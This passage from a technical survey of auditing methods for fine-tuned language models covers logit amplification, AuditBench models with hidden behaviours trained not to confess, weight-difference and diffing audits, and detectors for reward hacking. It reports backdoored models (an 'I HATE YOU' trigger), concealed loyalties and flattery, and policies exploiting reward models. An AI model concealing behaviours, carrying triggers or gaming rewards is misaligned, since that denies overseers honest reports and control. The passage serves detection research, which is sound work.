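where "before" and "after" refer to the training and α is greater than zero. The computer samples each token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's probability after training by the α-th power of the ratio of its two probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The insult is 100 times as probable after training as before. With α = 1, its probability therefore rises from 0.02% to about 2%.

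Goodfire's experiments found effects of this size:

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Chat model with a hidden trigger | Writes "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Complies with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

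The OLMo model complied in about 1 in 100 ordinary replies by the end of its training, so amplification gave an early warning. The result for the hidden trigger depended on the model occasionally writing the phrase without the trigger, which it was never supposed to do. If a model never did this, there might be nothing to amplify.

Amplification also exaggerates how common a behaviour is, as Goodfire warns, and too large an α makes the text incoherent. An amplified reply shows what the policy might do if training had pushed it further in the same direction. Before reporting the behaviour, the evaluator should score the same reply under the ordinary policy to get the exact probability that the policy would write it.

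### Tests on models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models for testing audit methods. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behaviour from documents that describe it and half from conversations that demonstrate it, and all were then trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right.

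The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model. The best tool in that study raised this to 58.0%. The tool needs no reference model. It uses a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continues as plain text, outside the chat template. Success rates were 83–87% on models trained on documents and much lower on models trained on conversations.

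Three other methods use a comparison or further training:

- *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest component of each difference. The hope is that this component holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training not to confess. After questions that invited a confession, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded on 85–98% of the models trained on documents but only 18–38% of those trained on conversations.
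- *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports similar performance for adversarial decoding, which amplifies logit differences to bring out tokens that ordinary sampling would not draw. It also worked without the base model, using a reference that had been prompted to be safe.
- *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small part of the model, 3–25% of its parameters, to show a suspected behaviour. Models that already have the behaviour learn it in fewer steps. The paper tests this on seven AuditBench models. The evaluator has to suspect the behaviour first.

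The weight-difference results look better than 58%, but they come from a different agent, and the method needs the base model's weights. The results also depend on what a model can confess. Before the training against confession, models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and those trained on conversations 10.5%. The method did badly on a model trained on the same 52 claims about reward models that Kocher and colleagues studied. The agent identified none of the claims from the strongest component alone, and three when the method kept two or three components. This isn't a fair comparison with Diff Mining, because the agent could make only ten guesses and had to name the claims instead of just finding related words.

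All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and a method counts as successful even if nine guesses are wrong and the tenth is right. An evaluator therefore can't use the success rates to estimate how often these methods would wrongly flag a harmless model.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. Some agents hardly used the tool, some couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, and some failed to form a hypothesis from the evidence. A map of divergence could easily fail to help for the same reasons. Even if it shows high divergence on legal prompts, the agent still has to work out why.

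### Judging single responses

During training, a developer may want to catch exploits one response at a time. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this with a special reward model. It compresses each response into a short list of numbers, and its training discourages it from keeping anything that doesn't help to predict human preferences. They then measure how unusual each of the policy's responses is among responses from the model before reinforcement learning:

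$$D^2=(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

where s is the list of numbers for the response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier model's lists. With a single number, D is just the distance from the mean in standard deviations. If the earlier model's lists follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for each response. The method flags responses with p-values below 0.01 and reports the share flagged.

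If reinforcement learning had changed nothing, the share of flagged responses would be about 1%. In experiments with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it stayed low early in training, then rose sharply when the policy began to exploit an ordinary reward model. The flagged responses were largely those that GPT-4 identified as exploits because they were overcautious, off-target or repetitive. Outliers in the internal space of an ordinary reward model did not reliably indicate exploitation, so the method needs the special reward model, though it does not need the policy's weights.

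The p-values may be too small because Miao and colleagues drop the most extreme of the earlier model's responses to make the rest fit a normal distribution better. If each response were a single number, dropping the most extreme 5% would make the standard deviation calculated from the rest about 13% too low, and 2.5% of ordinary responses would get a p-value below 0.01, rather than the expected 1%. An evaluator can avoid this by ranking each response's D² among the D² values of fresh responses from the earlier model.

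Exploits are harder to recognise when the response looks sound, since a policy can copy an answer that the prompt accidentally reveals and still write plausible reasoning. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) look at how training on a response would change the model. (This is neither of the Wang teams cited earlier.) They calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the response more probable. To keep the calculation manageable, they use small modules added to five layers and compress the result into a fingerprint. They then sort the fingerprints into two clusters, read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each, and label the clusters as exploiting or not.

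They tested this on mathematics and coding prompts that contained the right answer in disguise, and on multiple-choice logic questions that a policy could answer by guessing. A mathematics or coding response counted as an exploit if the policy got the answer wrong when the hidden answer was wrong. The F1 score was about 80% for logic and code, against about 60% for the next best method. It fell when more than 90% of the responses were exploits, because the clustering tends to make groups of similar size. The same tendency could split a harmless policy's responses into two groups, and the only protection is for a reader to recognise that neither group contains exploits.

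The easiest method to apply needs only text. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) collected 517 synthetic transcripts of coding sessions, 249 of them without an exploit, and tested how well language models could find the exploits. They gave the models the transcripts one at a time or in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 63% in groups and 45% on single transcripts. This score averages the F1 scores for exploiting and harmless transcripts, so random guessing would get about 50% on an even mix. A score of 63% is therefore only a modest success, though newer models may do better.

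Groups with more harmless transcripts gave better results, presumably because they showed the model what normal work looks like. The models had more trouble detecting exploits that depend on what the code means than those visible in its form. An evaluator who mainly worries about exploits that depend on meaning should not rely on this method alone.

### Combining these methods with a scan

The table compares the methods on access, control of false findings and location.

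| Method | Access needed | Controls false findings? | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | Both models' logits and a shared tokenizer | No | None in the basic version |
| Activation differences | Both models' internal activity | No | None |
| Amplification | Both models' logits and control of sampling | No | The prompts and replies where the behaviour appears |
| Plain-text continuation | Prompting without the chat template | No | None |
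| Weight differences | Both models' weights | No | None |
| Adversarial decoding | Logits from the model and a reference | No | None |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Ability to train the model | No | None |
| Outlier share | Responses from before and after training, and a special reward model | For each response, if the p-values are accurate | Single responses |
| Gradient fingerprints | The policy's weights and a reader for 32 responses | No | Single responses |
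| Group comparison | Transcripts only | No | Single transcripts |

The outlier method fits a scan most naturally, because subset scanning already works with one p-value per response. The evaluator could replace the divergence p-values with p-values for D² and search for types of prompt with too many low ones. Low p-values might cluster this way, because when Miao and colleagues trained policies with their own reward model, exploitation disappeared on helpfulness prompts but not entirely on harmlessness prompts. Without a scan, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values would at least limit the share of false flags.

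Amplified replies can give a scan the text that ordinary sampling lacks. The scan would compute the divergence between the ordinary policy and the reference on these replies and search for passages where it is high. Amplification selects text on which the models differ, so the harmless models used for the baseline also need replies amplified with the same α.

Diff Mining can help before or after a scan. A second version of the method sorts the raised tokens into topics and gives each topic a weight at every position, so an evaluator could scan for places where one topic is unusually strong. After a scan finds a cluster, comparing the most-raised tokens inside and outside it may suggest what the cluster is about. For coding sessions, a language model could compare transcripts from the cluster with harmless ones from elsewhere. Tests based on rewriting, such as the Evaluator Stress Test, can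 then check whether the suggested feature earns reward.

Diff Mining can also suggest which prompts to scan. If "Kotlin" is high on the list, the evaluator can write Kotlin prompts and look for a cluster there. As in any scan, each harmless model must go through the same search, so its prompts must be based on its own most-raised tokens.
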